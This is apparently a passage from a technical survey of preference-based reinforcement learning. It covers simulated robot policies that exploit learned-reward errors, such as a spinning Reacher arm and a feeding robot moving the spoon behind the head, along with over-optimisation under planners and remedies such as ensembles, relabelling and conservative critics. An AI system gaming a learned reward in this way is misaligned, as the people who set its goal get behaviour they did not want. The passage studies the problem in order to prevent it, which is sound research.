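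The two studies contradict each other on a dataset from partway through a hopper's training. Luu and colleagues found scripted labels ineffective there, even in large numbers, and used human ones instead. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the standard reward model scored 62.8 on this dataset with scripted labels and only 11.6 with human ones. Both teams trained their policies with the same offline algorithm, so the result must depend on other details, such as how they fitted and scaled the reward. An earlier comparison, in the work on Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization, also found that one method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. Scripted results are therefore not an upper limit on what people can teach.

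Scripted benchmarks are useful for testing whether an algorithm can recover a known reward from comparisons, and for tracing a failure to its cause. They are less reliable for choosing between algorithms. In the walking tasks of the Preference Transformer study, the equal-weight model with memory scored 5.5 points higher than the transformer with scripted labels, but 12.7 points lower with human labels. Much of this reversal comes from one hopper dataset with very large variation between runs, so the evidence is only suggestive. Adding random errors to a scripted teacher would not reproduce the disagreement over the flipped ant, because that disagreement comes from a preference that the true reward does not include.

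The human evidence is also limited. The labellers in the continuous control studies of 2023 and 2026 were the researchers and four other people, and the researchers knew the task and how they would score the agent. The 50 crowdworkers in the 2022 study are a much better sample of ordinary teachers, but they judged a van moving on a grid rather than a continuous control task. All of these studies scored the finished agents mainly by the benchmark's reward, so an agent could lose points for avoiding falls even if it had learned to do so because its teacher preferred it.

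## Why an accurate preference predictor can train a bad policy

A policy trained to maximise a learned reward can do poorly under the true reward, even when nearly every preference label is correct and the learned reward makes few errors on held-out comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this reward misidentification.

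Researchers test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of clips kept out of the training data. These pairs normally come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so a high score shows only that the model can rank behaviour similar to that in the recordings. A policy trained to maximise the learned reward may soon behave quite differently from what was recorded.

### The spoon behind the head

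In one task that Tien and colleagues studied, a simulated robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The spoon is in front of the person's face in almost all of the recorded runs. In a simplified version, let $y$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in metres, negative if the spoon is behind the mouth, and let the true reward be $-\lvert y\rvert$ at each step. Suppose that $y$ is never negative in the training clips.

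A reward of $-y$ then fits the labels exactly as well. If the spoon is at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one clip and stays at 0.3 in another, the sums are −0.6 and −0.9 under both rewards. More comparisons of such clips would not help, and both rewards would rank every held-out pair correctly. They differ only behind the mouth:

| Behaviour over 100 steps | Return under $-\lvert y\rvert$ | Return under $-y$ |
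|---|---|---|
| Spoon stays at the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| Spoon stays 0.2 m in front | −20 | −20 |
| Spoon stays 0.2 m behind | −20 | +20 |

The reward network still outputs a number for positions behind the head. In the training data, the reward rises as $y$ falls towards zero, and a smooth network will often continue that trend below zero. The reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted return, so if the learned reward keeps rising past the mouth, training pushes the spoon behind the head, where there are no labels to check the prediction against.

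One comparison between the first and third rows would expose the error, because $-y$ gives the correct answer a probability near zero. But if only one held-out pair in a hundred contained such a clip, $-y$ would still predict 99% of the answers.

### Accurate rewards, failed policies

The real experiment covered feeding, scratching an itch on a person's arm, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. A scripted teacher compared every pair of the 324 recordings without error, which gave 52,326 labels. The team fitted the reward model to these labels, froze it, and trained a policy on it for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

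| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Learned return of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one on every task, so the optimiser did not cause the failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun, the feeding robot moved the spoon towards or behind the head, and the scratching robot flailed.

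More labels helped on one task, feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.06 with 780 labels to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with 52,326. On the other two tasks, it never exceeded 0.10. On Reacher, going from the smallest to the largest set raised the test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% but lowered the true return from −13 to −43. Most labels in the largest set can be deduced from the others, because an error-free ranking of its 324 runs contains at most about 2,240 bits of information.

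HalfCheetah was an exception. With 780 labels, the bad policy again scored higher than the expert under the learned reward, but with 7,140 the two scored about the same, and with 52,326 the expert scored much higher. The policy trained on that last reward earned 1,237, compared with the expert's 3,447, because the optimiser did not find the behaviour with the highest learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward to the task's simplicity, since the true reward is essentially forward speed and the reward model receives that speed as an input. Much of the evidence that PbRL works in continuous control comes from running tasks like this one, which may make reward learning look easier than it is.

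### What makes it worse

In the Reacher task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the torques. The reward model also received distractors, inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as the joints' angular velocities. High velocity was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the model learned a small positive weight for velocity. A spinning arm reaches velocities far outside the recorded range, where even a small weight produces a large predicted reward. Removing distractors improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

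Larger reward networks did not reliably help either. Results improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task, and only with the largest dataset. With 780 labels, larger networks did worse.

Wrong labels harmed the policies much more than they reduced test accuracy. In one test, a stochastic teacher, which errs mostly on near-ties, mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Reward models trained on its labels predicted held-out preferences at least as well as models trained on error-free labels, but produced far worse policies. The same happened with a teacher that skips pairs of poor runs. Lee and colleagues had found that skipping did fairly little harm, but their agents kept sending new queries during training. With a fixed set of recordings, skipping may leave the reward model with too few examples of bad behaviour.

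In another test, Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from both the reward model and the policy. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of runs. With the particles visible, it succeeded in 97%. The main experiment's figure was 60%, so results on this task vary a lot between experiments. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without observing the food, which shows that the reward model needed the food data to learn what to reward, even though the policy could do the task without it.

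Learning failed on the itch-scratching task even with error-free labels, every relevant input and no irrelevant ones. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Performance rose sharply once the team added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. This input gave the network the hardest part of the reward to learn.

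### Optimising harder

Optimising a learned reward can also improve an agent's behaviour at first and then make it worse, which is called over-optimisation. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this with a planner so that they could adjust the strength of optimisation directly. At each step, the planner samples 256 sequences of 20 actions around what a cloned policy (one trained to imitate recorded behaviour) would do, scores them with the learned reward, and executes the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search weights the sequences almost equally, while hard search puts almost all the weight on the best-scoring one. The planner predicts outcomes with the true simulator, so errors in a dynamics model could not affect the results.

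| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 scripted labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 scripted labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

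Hard search on the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy in every row. With the true reward, it beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, where looking 20 steps ahead misses later falls. On an additional task, opening a window, search on the learned reward helped at every label budget. A stronger planner, modelled on UBP2, did best of all with the true reward and worst with the learned one on the robot arm. It scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded.

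One of the researchers labelled the drawer clips by comparing them without knowing their true returns. The resulting reward model had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 97%, but hard search with it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The cause was probably the 55 pairs, out of 300, whose clips the labeller could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they used only the other 245, also in their true order. The planner chooses among similar plans, so it depends on close comparisons, which an accuracy score for clear-cut pairs does not measure.

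They also prove how far the planner's predictions can mislead it. Let the gain be how much the weighted choice of plans improves on the average candidate. Then

$$\lvert \text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain} \rvert \le \sigma_e\, s$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the candidates. The number $s$ is zero if all candidates have equal weight and $\sqrt{N-1}$ if the planner always picks the best of $N$, which is about 16 for 256 candidates. Suppose the predicted returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 256 then scores about 2.8 above average. If $\sigma_e$ is only 0.2, the true gain could still be as low as $2.8 - 3.2 = -0.4$. That worst case requires almost all of the error to fall on the top-scoring plan, but search favours plans that the model overrates.

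### Labelling the agent's own behaviour

If the policy leaves the region that the labels cover, the natural remedy is to label what it does outside that region, which helped in the 2017 experiments. Bakshi and Bose also found a clear benefit on the drawer task when they spent half of a budget of 500 scripted labels on runs produced by the planner. Under hard search, the return rose from 504 to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs, up from 11 of 20.

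Tien and colleagues got a different result in a preliminary test. They started with a reward model and policy trained on recorded runs. In each round, they sampled ten runs from the current policy, compared these with one another and with the recorded runs, and updated both networks. Even with the smallest set of recordings, each round would have added 445 comparisons. After 50 rounds, the test error was very low but the policy still performed poorly. It is unclear why so many labels on the agent's own behaviour did not help, though fine-tuning networks that had already learned the wrong reward may be harder than starting again.

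Training with online labels can also produce a good policy but a reward that trains new policies badly. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained policies and rewards together on HalfCheetah, then froze each reward and used it to train new policies from scratch. Training the original policy for eight million steps instead of one million, with the same number of labels, improved that policy but made the new ones worse. With more training between queries, most of the labelled clips showed fast running, and few showed the transition from bad movement to good. The team suspects that this made the reward model less useful for training policies from scratch. The problem matters mainly when the reward will be reused with a different algorithm or robot, since the original policy still works well.

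### Ensembles and caution

An ensemble can reduce the chance that the policy exploits one network's error, because averaging shrinks errors that the networks do not share. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small grid task where the agent should stay in one of two rooms. With a single reward network, some of the new policies received almost no reward. With an ensemble of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. They did not report this test for HalfCheetah.

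A pessimistic ensemble also subtracts the networks' disagreement from their average. In the hard-search experiments, this raised the drawer return with scripted labels from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. Combining it with labels on the planner's own runs gave a return of 975, about the same as with 2,000 labels from recordings. But it failed with the human labels, where the drawer opened in only one of ten runs, and it did not help with the plate. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement underestimated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because networks trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes.

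They therefore also estimated the error from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidate plans, and used the estimate to limit how hard the planner searched. When the pairs were ranked by true return, the robot succeeded in every run on both arm tasks. Its returns of 840 to 959 were still below the cloned policy's, and for the reward model trained on human labels, the rule switched off the search. This is a useful safeguard, but on these tasks it worked mainly by limiting the influence of the learned reward. It also depends on who ranks the pairs. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs with rankings from the person who had labelled the training data, but in all 10 with a second person's rankings.

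Another cautious approach is to penalise unfamiliar behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish recorded states and actions from those the policy produced, and subtracted from the reward a penalty based on the network's output. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit this network's errors too.

### Asking what mattered

When two features always occur together in the data, a teacher could say which one mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits the reward for each clip into a part along this vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the teacher's choice and keeps the remainder about equal for the two clips.

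In their test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. For picking up the cube, an ordinary reward model trained on two tasks got 60% of the swapped comparisons right, and the new method got 82%. With camera images, the scores were 17% and 71%. An adapted form of an earlier method based on questions about individual features got only 62% without images and 29% with them. With reasons for only a quarter of the labels, the new method still got 78% right without images. Policies trained on the new rewards also succeeded more often. But a program wrote both the labels and the reasons, and people's reasons may be vaguer or wrong. Reasons may also help the feeding robot less, because even if a person named the right feature by saying "the spoon is closer", the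 reward model would still lack examples from behind the head.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tries to resolve such confusion by choosing better comparisons. In some of its grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In the recorded runs, the agent walks to the goal and stops, so calm water predicts success, and the reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. The paper's method, IMPEC, selects the run whose rank would reveal the most about the reward network's weights. It then inserts that run into a ranked list, so a few answers provide comparisons with every other run on the list.

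IMPEC had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. On a task that involved avoiding lava, it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because each task had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs. They also kept the number of wrong labels low, which matters because a wrong answer during sorting can affect many of the derived comparisons. Nobody has shown that the method works in continuous control.

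### Predicting the outcome before training

Since held-out accuracy is a poor guide, researchers have looked for other ways to judge a reward before training a policy on it. EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced, measures the distance between two reward functions. It first removes differences that cannot change the best policy, such as a bonus for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving it. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a set of transitions from one state to the next:

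$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are opposite. In a continuous maze, a reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true reward, and policies trained on it earned −5.6, close to the −5.2 earned by policies trained on the true reward. But the distance depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Another reward was designed to match the true one except for a higher value at a spot far from the goal. Its distance was 0.02 on transitions from random behaviour, but policies trained on it earned −30.4. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot, the distance rose to 0.40.

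Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R,\hat R)$$

for finite problems, with a related result for continuous ones. Here $K$ is large if the two optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the data. If all rewards have about the same magnitude, this bound is lower than the largest possible loss only when $D$ is below $1/(8K)$. With $K = 10$, that means a distance below 0.0125, far smaller than the preference-learned reward achieved in the maze.

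In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that EPIC distance could rank learned rewards in the wrong order. On the recorded runs, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one learned from error-free labels (0.165). On the behaviour that policies produced during training, the reward learned from noisy labels was further away (0.164, compared with 0.130). The second measurement is more informative, but it is available only after training.

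EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as an arm jumping from one position to another, where a learned reward is unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, which uses a model of the dynamics to stay close to possible transitions. On a version of Reacher, policies earned 32.8 with a reward learned from preferences and 82.3 with one fitted directly to reward values. On data from random behaviour, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the preference-learned reward (0.165) than for the fitted one (0.182), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 and 0.050). In a second task, however, a DARD distance of 0.110 went with only a small loss of return, so the size of the distance does not show how well a policy will perform. DARD is also unreliable when time steps are short and the reward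 changes smoothly, which is common in continuous control.

Both distances require the true reward, which is unavailable in the situations PbRL is meant for. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), requires only human rankings. For pairs, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it as the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by a total that allows for ties. Without ties, a reward that ranks 97% of pairs correctly scores 0.94. The coefficient therefore has the same weakness as accuracy, and $-y$ gets a perfect score on clips with the spoon in front of the mouth.

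Testing the reward model on the behaviour of the policy about to be optimised has given better predictions of how optimisation will affect the true return. The drawer reward model trained on 500 labels got 88% of held-out pairs right, but across the planner's candidates its predicted returns had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ones. In 11 of 13 settings, Bakshi and Bose could predict from this correlation, to within 6%, how the true return would initially change as the search intensified.

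*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related check to reward models that score videos of robots. One task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. A reward model called Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all runs. If training maximises reward with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from the initial policy, the ideal result multiplies the frequency of each run by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. Both outcomes should therefore become more common, since both score well above average. If $\beta = 0.5$ and every run scores the average for its type, successes would rise to about 30% of runs and wrong drawers to 23%. In the actual training, they rose to 27% and 25%.

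The check consists of running the initial policy, labeling the outcomes, and seeing whether a particular kind of failure scores higher than the runs it could replace. It predicted correctly in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training one policy. The check also led to a repair for training in simulation, which returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position and renders the images again before scoring a run. With this change, successes rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer outcomes by only 2.

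But this check works only if someone knows which failure to look for and the initial policy produces it at least occasionally. If no early run includes a spinning arm or a spoon behind the head, the check cannot show how the reward model would score it.

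## Training a policy while the learned reward changes

Tien and colleagues froze each reward model before training a policy on it. Most PbRL algorithms instead refit the reward model many times during training, so the reward that the policy maximises keeps changing (a non-stationary reward). The harm this does depends mainly on whether the agent learns from old experience.

### How an outdated reward spreads

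Many PbRL systems for continuous control build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. The agent stores every step it takes in a replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches from the buffer and trains its critic $Q$ to match the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s_{t+1},a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

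Here $\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, and the term with $\alpha$ encourages exploration by adding a bonus for varied actions. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a stored reward stays correct however old it is. In PbRL, $r_t$ is what the reward model predicted when the agent stored the step. Suppose this is too high by 0.6 at every step. The target is then too high by 0.6 directly, and it also contains the value of the next state, which is too high for the same reason. At a discount factor of 0.99, the errors add up to

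$$0.6\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.6}{1-0.99}=60$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in PEBBLE, values lie between −100 and 100, excluding the exploration bonus, so an error of 60 is 30% of the range.

Outdated rewards can mislead the policy when they distort the critic's values more for some actions than for others. An equal error of 60 on every action would not change the policy, which depends only on which actions have higher values. Suppose a robot earned 0.8 per step for hopping under an old reward model but earns 0.2 under the new one, while running earns 0.5 under both. If a gait's value is 100 times its reward per step, hopping is now worth 20 and running 50. A critic trained on the outdated rewards still values hopping at 80, so the policy keeps hopping. If half of the stored hopping steps carry the new reward, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.5 and values the two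 gaits equally.

On-policy algorithms such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor PPO largely avoid training on outdated rewards, because they update the policy from experience it has just collected and then discard that experience. However, they need far more experience than off-policy algorithms. A policy that improves slowly also produces mediocre clips for longer, which can waste labels as well as simulator time.

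### PEBBLE step by step

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made off-policy learning work with a changing reward. Training starts with 10,000 steps without any labels. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ in the replay buffer. A neighbour at a distance of 0.1 gives a reward of −2.3, and one at a distance of 2 gives 0.7. Maximising this reward approximately maximises the entropy of the visited states, so the first clips that the teacher sees show a range of movements.

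PEBBLE then alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy. On the walking tasks, it sends the teacher a batch of queries about 50-step clips every 20,000 steps and refits three reward networks to the labels. It then recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer with the new model, and SAC continues training with the new rewards. This recomputation, called relabelling, needs no teacher and little computation. With a budget of 1,400 labels, each batch has 140 queries on Cheetah and Walker, so the labels run out after about 200,000 steps and the reward stops changing.

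Relabelling corrects $r_t$ in the target but not $\bar Q$, which still reflects the old rewards. PEBBLE moves $\bar Q$ 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second update. Even if the critic always matched its target exactly, a uniform error of 60 in $\bar Q$ would still be about 36 after 20,000 updates, which is when the next labels arrive if there is one update per time step. An error confined to one gait would fade about as slowly if the robot tended to stay in that gait.

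Despite this delay, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward when given 1,400 labels from an error-free scripted teacher. This held on Cheetah run, Walker walk and Quadruped walk, over ten runs each. The PPO version of the 2017 algorithm did not match ordinary PPO, even with up to 2,100 labels. Pre-training improved that version too, on Walker and Quadruped.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but with more labels. Lee and colleagues used 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the 3 to 5 seconds per query that contractors took in 2017, 50,000 labels would take a person 42 to 69 hours. But the clips on these tasks were only ten steps long, so 10,000 labels covered at most 200,000 steps, not much more than the 140,000 that 1,400 labels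 covered on the walking tasks.

On Quadruped with 1,400 labels, the team added relabelling and then pre-training to measure what each contributed. Relabelling improved performance substantially, and pre-training then improved both learning speed and final return. This supports the explanation based on outdated rewards, though the evidence comes from a single task.

The researchers also acted as teachers, using 50 queries to teach a cart to swing a pole, 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and 50 to teach the hopper to do a backflip. The 2017 team had used 900 queries to teach repeated backflips. On Walker, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. An agent trained with 200 human labels walked on both legs. The researchers demonstrated these results on video, and the people who gave the feedback knew the algorithm well.

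In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had five students from unrelated fields provide labels for the backflip task, telling them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels disagreed with an expert-written backflip reward. RIME learned consecutive backflips from these labels, while PEBBLE did much worse.

### What relabelling leaves unsolved

Switching from pre-training to learned rewards can undo some of what the agent has learned. PEBBLE keeps the pre-trained policy but resets the critic, which must then learn from a reward model fitted to the first few labels. Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at this point on Walker and Quadruped when 30% of the labels were wrong. To avoid this, RIME first trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The critic and the reward model are then consistent at the switch, so the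 agent can keep both.

With 10% of labels wrong, this warm start alone raised PEBBLE's return on Walker from 749 to 821, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. It helped more when combined with RIME's filter for wrong labels, where the return rose from 688 with the filter alone to 909 with the full method. With 30% of labels wrong, the return rose from 457 to 741. The warm start probably helps the filter recognise wrong labels as well as making the switch smoother.

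The reward network can also overfit. Labels that mark one clip as definitely better keep pushing the two clips' predicted rewards further apart, so a network trained on 100 such labels can fit them all and still be wrong about other clips. The earliest labels are especially risky because the network learns them first, and they compare behaviour that the policy will soon abandon.

The critic adds its own errors. Suppose ten actions are all worth 50, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 58. The policy moves towards overestimated actions, and their inflated values enter the critic's targets for earlier states. SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to limit this overestimation.

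Critics also overestimate the value of actions when trained on the true reward. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) reports that layer normalisation, a standard way of keeping a network's internal signals on a steady scale, reduced this overestimation more than techniques designed for the purpose. In PbRL, the reward model can also overrate an action, and even a critic that predicted the learned reward perfectly would reproduce that error.

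These errors can reinforce one another. The critic spreads an inflated reward to earlier states, the policy shifts towards the overrated behaviour, and the agent collects experience on which the reward model is even less reliable. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* finds that reward models often fail on new behaviour close to the current policy, where their errors misdirect the next update. Its method explores rarely visited areas near the policy and includes both familiar and unfamiliar clips in its queries. New labels can stop the cycle if the teacher sees the overrated behaviour before the query budget runs out.

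A lower discount factor would limit how much reward errors accumulate. At 0.9, an error of 0.6 per step adds up to 6, compared with 60 at 0.99, but a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% as much as an immediate one. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for recorded data, adjusts the discount factor to limit the effect of reward errors.

### Using the critic to correct the reward

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) trains the reward model partly on how well the critic predicts the teacher's labels. It treats this as a bilevel problem, in which the outer level adjusts the reward and the inner level trains the agent on it.

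At each outer update, the algorithm copies the critic's weights $\theta$ and takes one trial step on the copy, using rewards from the current model with weights $\psi$:

$$\hat\theta(\psi)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta J_Q(\theta,\psi)$$

where $J_Q$ is the squared difference between the critic's estimates and their targets. The copy then predicts each label from its value for the first state and action in each clip:

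$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp Q_{\hat\theta}(s^1_1,a^1_1)}{\exp Q_{\hat\theta}(s^1_1,a^1_1)+\exp Q_{\hat\theta}(s^2_1,a^2_1)}$$

Values of 52 and 50 give the first clip a probability of 88%. The cross-entropy loss $L$ measures how well these predictions fit the labels. Because $\hat\theta$ depends on $\psi$, the algorithm can differentiate through the trial step. For the reward of one sampled step, the derivative is

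$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s,a)}=2\eta\,\nabla_{\hat\theta}L^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

A higher reward for a step raises the critic's value at that step and, because the weights are shared, in similar situations. If this makes the critic predict the labels better, the derivative of its prediction loss with respect to that reward is negative, so the update raises the reward. The algorithm then discards the trial copy of the critic and uses the new reward to update the real critic and the policy. It also still trains the reward model with the usual preference loss.

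The outer loss has a weakness, because the critic estimates the return if the agent takes the clip's first action and then follows its current policy, while the teacher judges all the actions in the recording. If a later bad action makes the robot trip, the teacher may reject the clip even though its first action was good. The update then treats a reasonable value estimate as a mistake. This may be one reason the usual preference loss is still necessary.

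Liu and colleagues tested Meta-Reward-Net with an error-free teacher. They used 100 labels for Walker, Cheetah, pressing a button and opening a window, 700 for Quadruped, 1,000 for opening a door or a drawer, 4,000 for Sweep Into and 10,000 for Hammer. Meta-Reward-Net generally did clearly better than PEBBLE and SURF, though on the Meta-World tasks all three did worse than SAC with the true reward. On Walker and the door task, the team varied the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 and found that Meta-Reward-Net's advantage shrank as labels increased.

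Cheng and colleagues later compared Meta-Reward-Net with PEBBLE using larger budgets. The table gives returns for the walking tasks and success rates in per cent for the arm tasks. The columns for wrong labels show averages over five error rates of up to 30%, with more labels used at the higher error rates.

| Task | PEBBLE, correct labels | Meta-Reward-Net, correct labels | PEBBLE, some wrong | Meta-Reward-Net, some wrong |
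|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Quadruped walk | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 50 | 43 |
| Hammer | 37 | 67 | 26 | 6 |

Meta-Reward-Net did at least as well on all four tasks with correct labels, but the standard deviations are large, about 40 percentage points on Hammer. It did worse on all four with wrong labels, which makes sense because a wrong label affects the reward model twice, through the usual loss and through the critic.

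Meta-Reward-Net also treats the set of labelled clips as given, although the reward influences which clips the agent produces. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) accounts for this dependence. The outer level of its method scores the reward on clips from the policy that is optimal for that reward. Its tests on Walker walk and Cheetah run use 500 scripted labels.

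### Restraining the reward model and the policy

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, treat overfitting and overestimation separately. For the reward model, they replace the label weights (1, 0) with $(1-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$. The loss for a pair is then lowest at a finite gap between the predicted sums:

$$\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

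This gap is 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The paper calls the technique preference margin regularisation, but it is the same label smoothing that hardly helped in B-Pref's test with a mistaken teacher. Cheng and colleagues also found it almost useless when 30% of labels were wrong: the Walker score was 425 with it and 431 without it. Bai and colleagues used correct labels but far fewer of them, and found that tasks with few labels benefited from a larger $\varepsilon$. Smoothing therefore seems to help more when there are too few labels than when many labels are wrong.

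For the policy, STAR trains a second, conservative critic $Q_\xi$ that only uses actions the agent has actually taken. Its target contains a soft maximum over the recorded actions:

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal B}\big[\exp(Q_\xi(s,a)/\beta)\big]$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the replay buffer. Suppose two recorded actions are equally common and have values of 10 and 20, while the main critic gives an untried action a value of 40. The soft maximum is 17.2 for $\beta=5$. It approaches the average, 15, as $\beta$ grows and the maximum, 20, as $\beta$ shrinks, but it ignores the 40. STAR turns the conservative values into a reference policy and penalises the main policy for departing from it. For finite problems, Bai and colleagues prove that the conservative values never exceed the optimal ones. Both kinds of value use the learned reward, so the theorem offers no protection if the reward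 model overrates something the agent has already done.

The team tested STAR with 100 labels each on Cheetah run, pressing a button and opening a window, 200 on Walker walk, 1,000 on Quadruped walk and 4,000 on Sweep Into. On the three locomotion tasks, STAR's return averaged 88% of SAC's, compared with 78% for Meta-Reward-Net and 70% for PEBBLE. On the three arm tasks, STAR's success rate equalled SAC's on average, while Meta-Reward-Net's averaged 61% of SAC's and PEBBLE's 36%.

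STAR builds on TD3, whereas PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net use SAC, another off-policy algorithm. Tests that removed one part of STAR at a time are therefore a better guide to what its two regularisers contribute than comparisons with those methods. The table gives the return on Cheetah run and the success rate (%) on the other tasks.

| Task | Neither | Label smoothing only | Conservative critic only | Both |
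|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window Open | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Sweep Into | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |

Each regulariser helped on every task, and together they helped more. The 65% success rate on Window Open is hard to reconcile with the method matching SAC on the arm tasks, unless SAC also failed often or the two results come from different points in training.

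Bai and colleagues also report that critics on Cheetah run overestimated the true value by 32% with SURF, 25% with Meta-Reward-Net and 7% with STAR. These percentages include both the critic's own error and any difference between the learned and true rewards, because the critic estimates value under the learned reward but is compared with value under the true one. If the learned reward averaged 0.66 per step and the true reward averaged 0.5, even a perfect critic would appear to overestimate by 32%.

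### Resetting what the networks learned early

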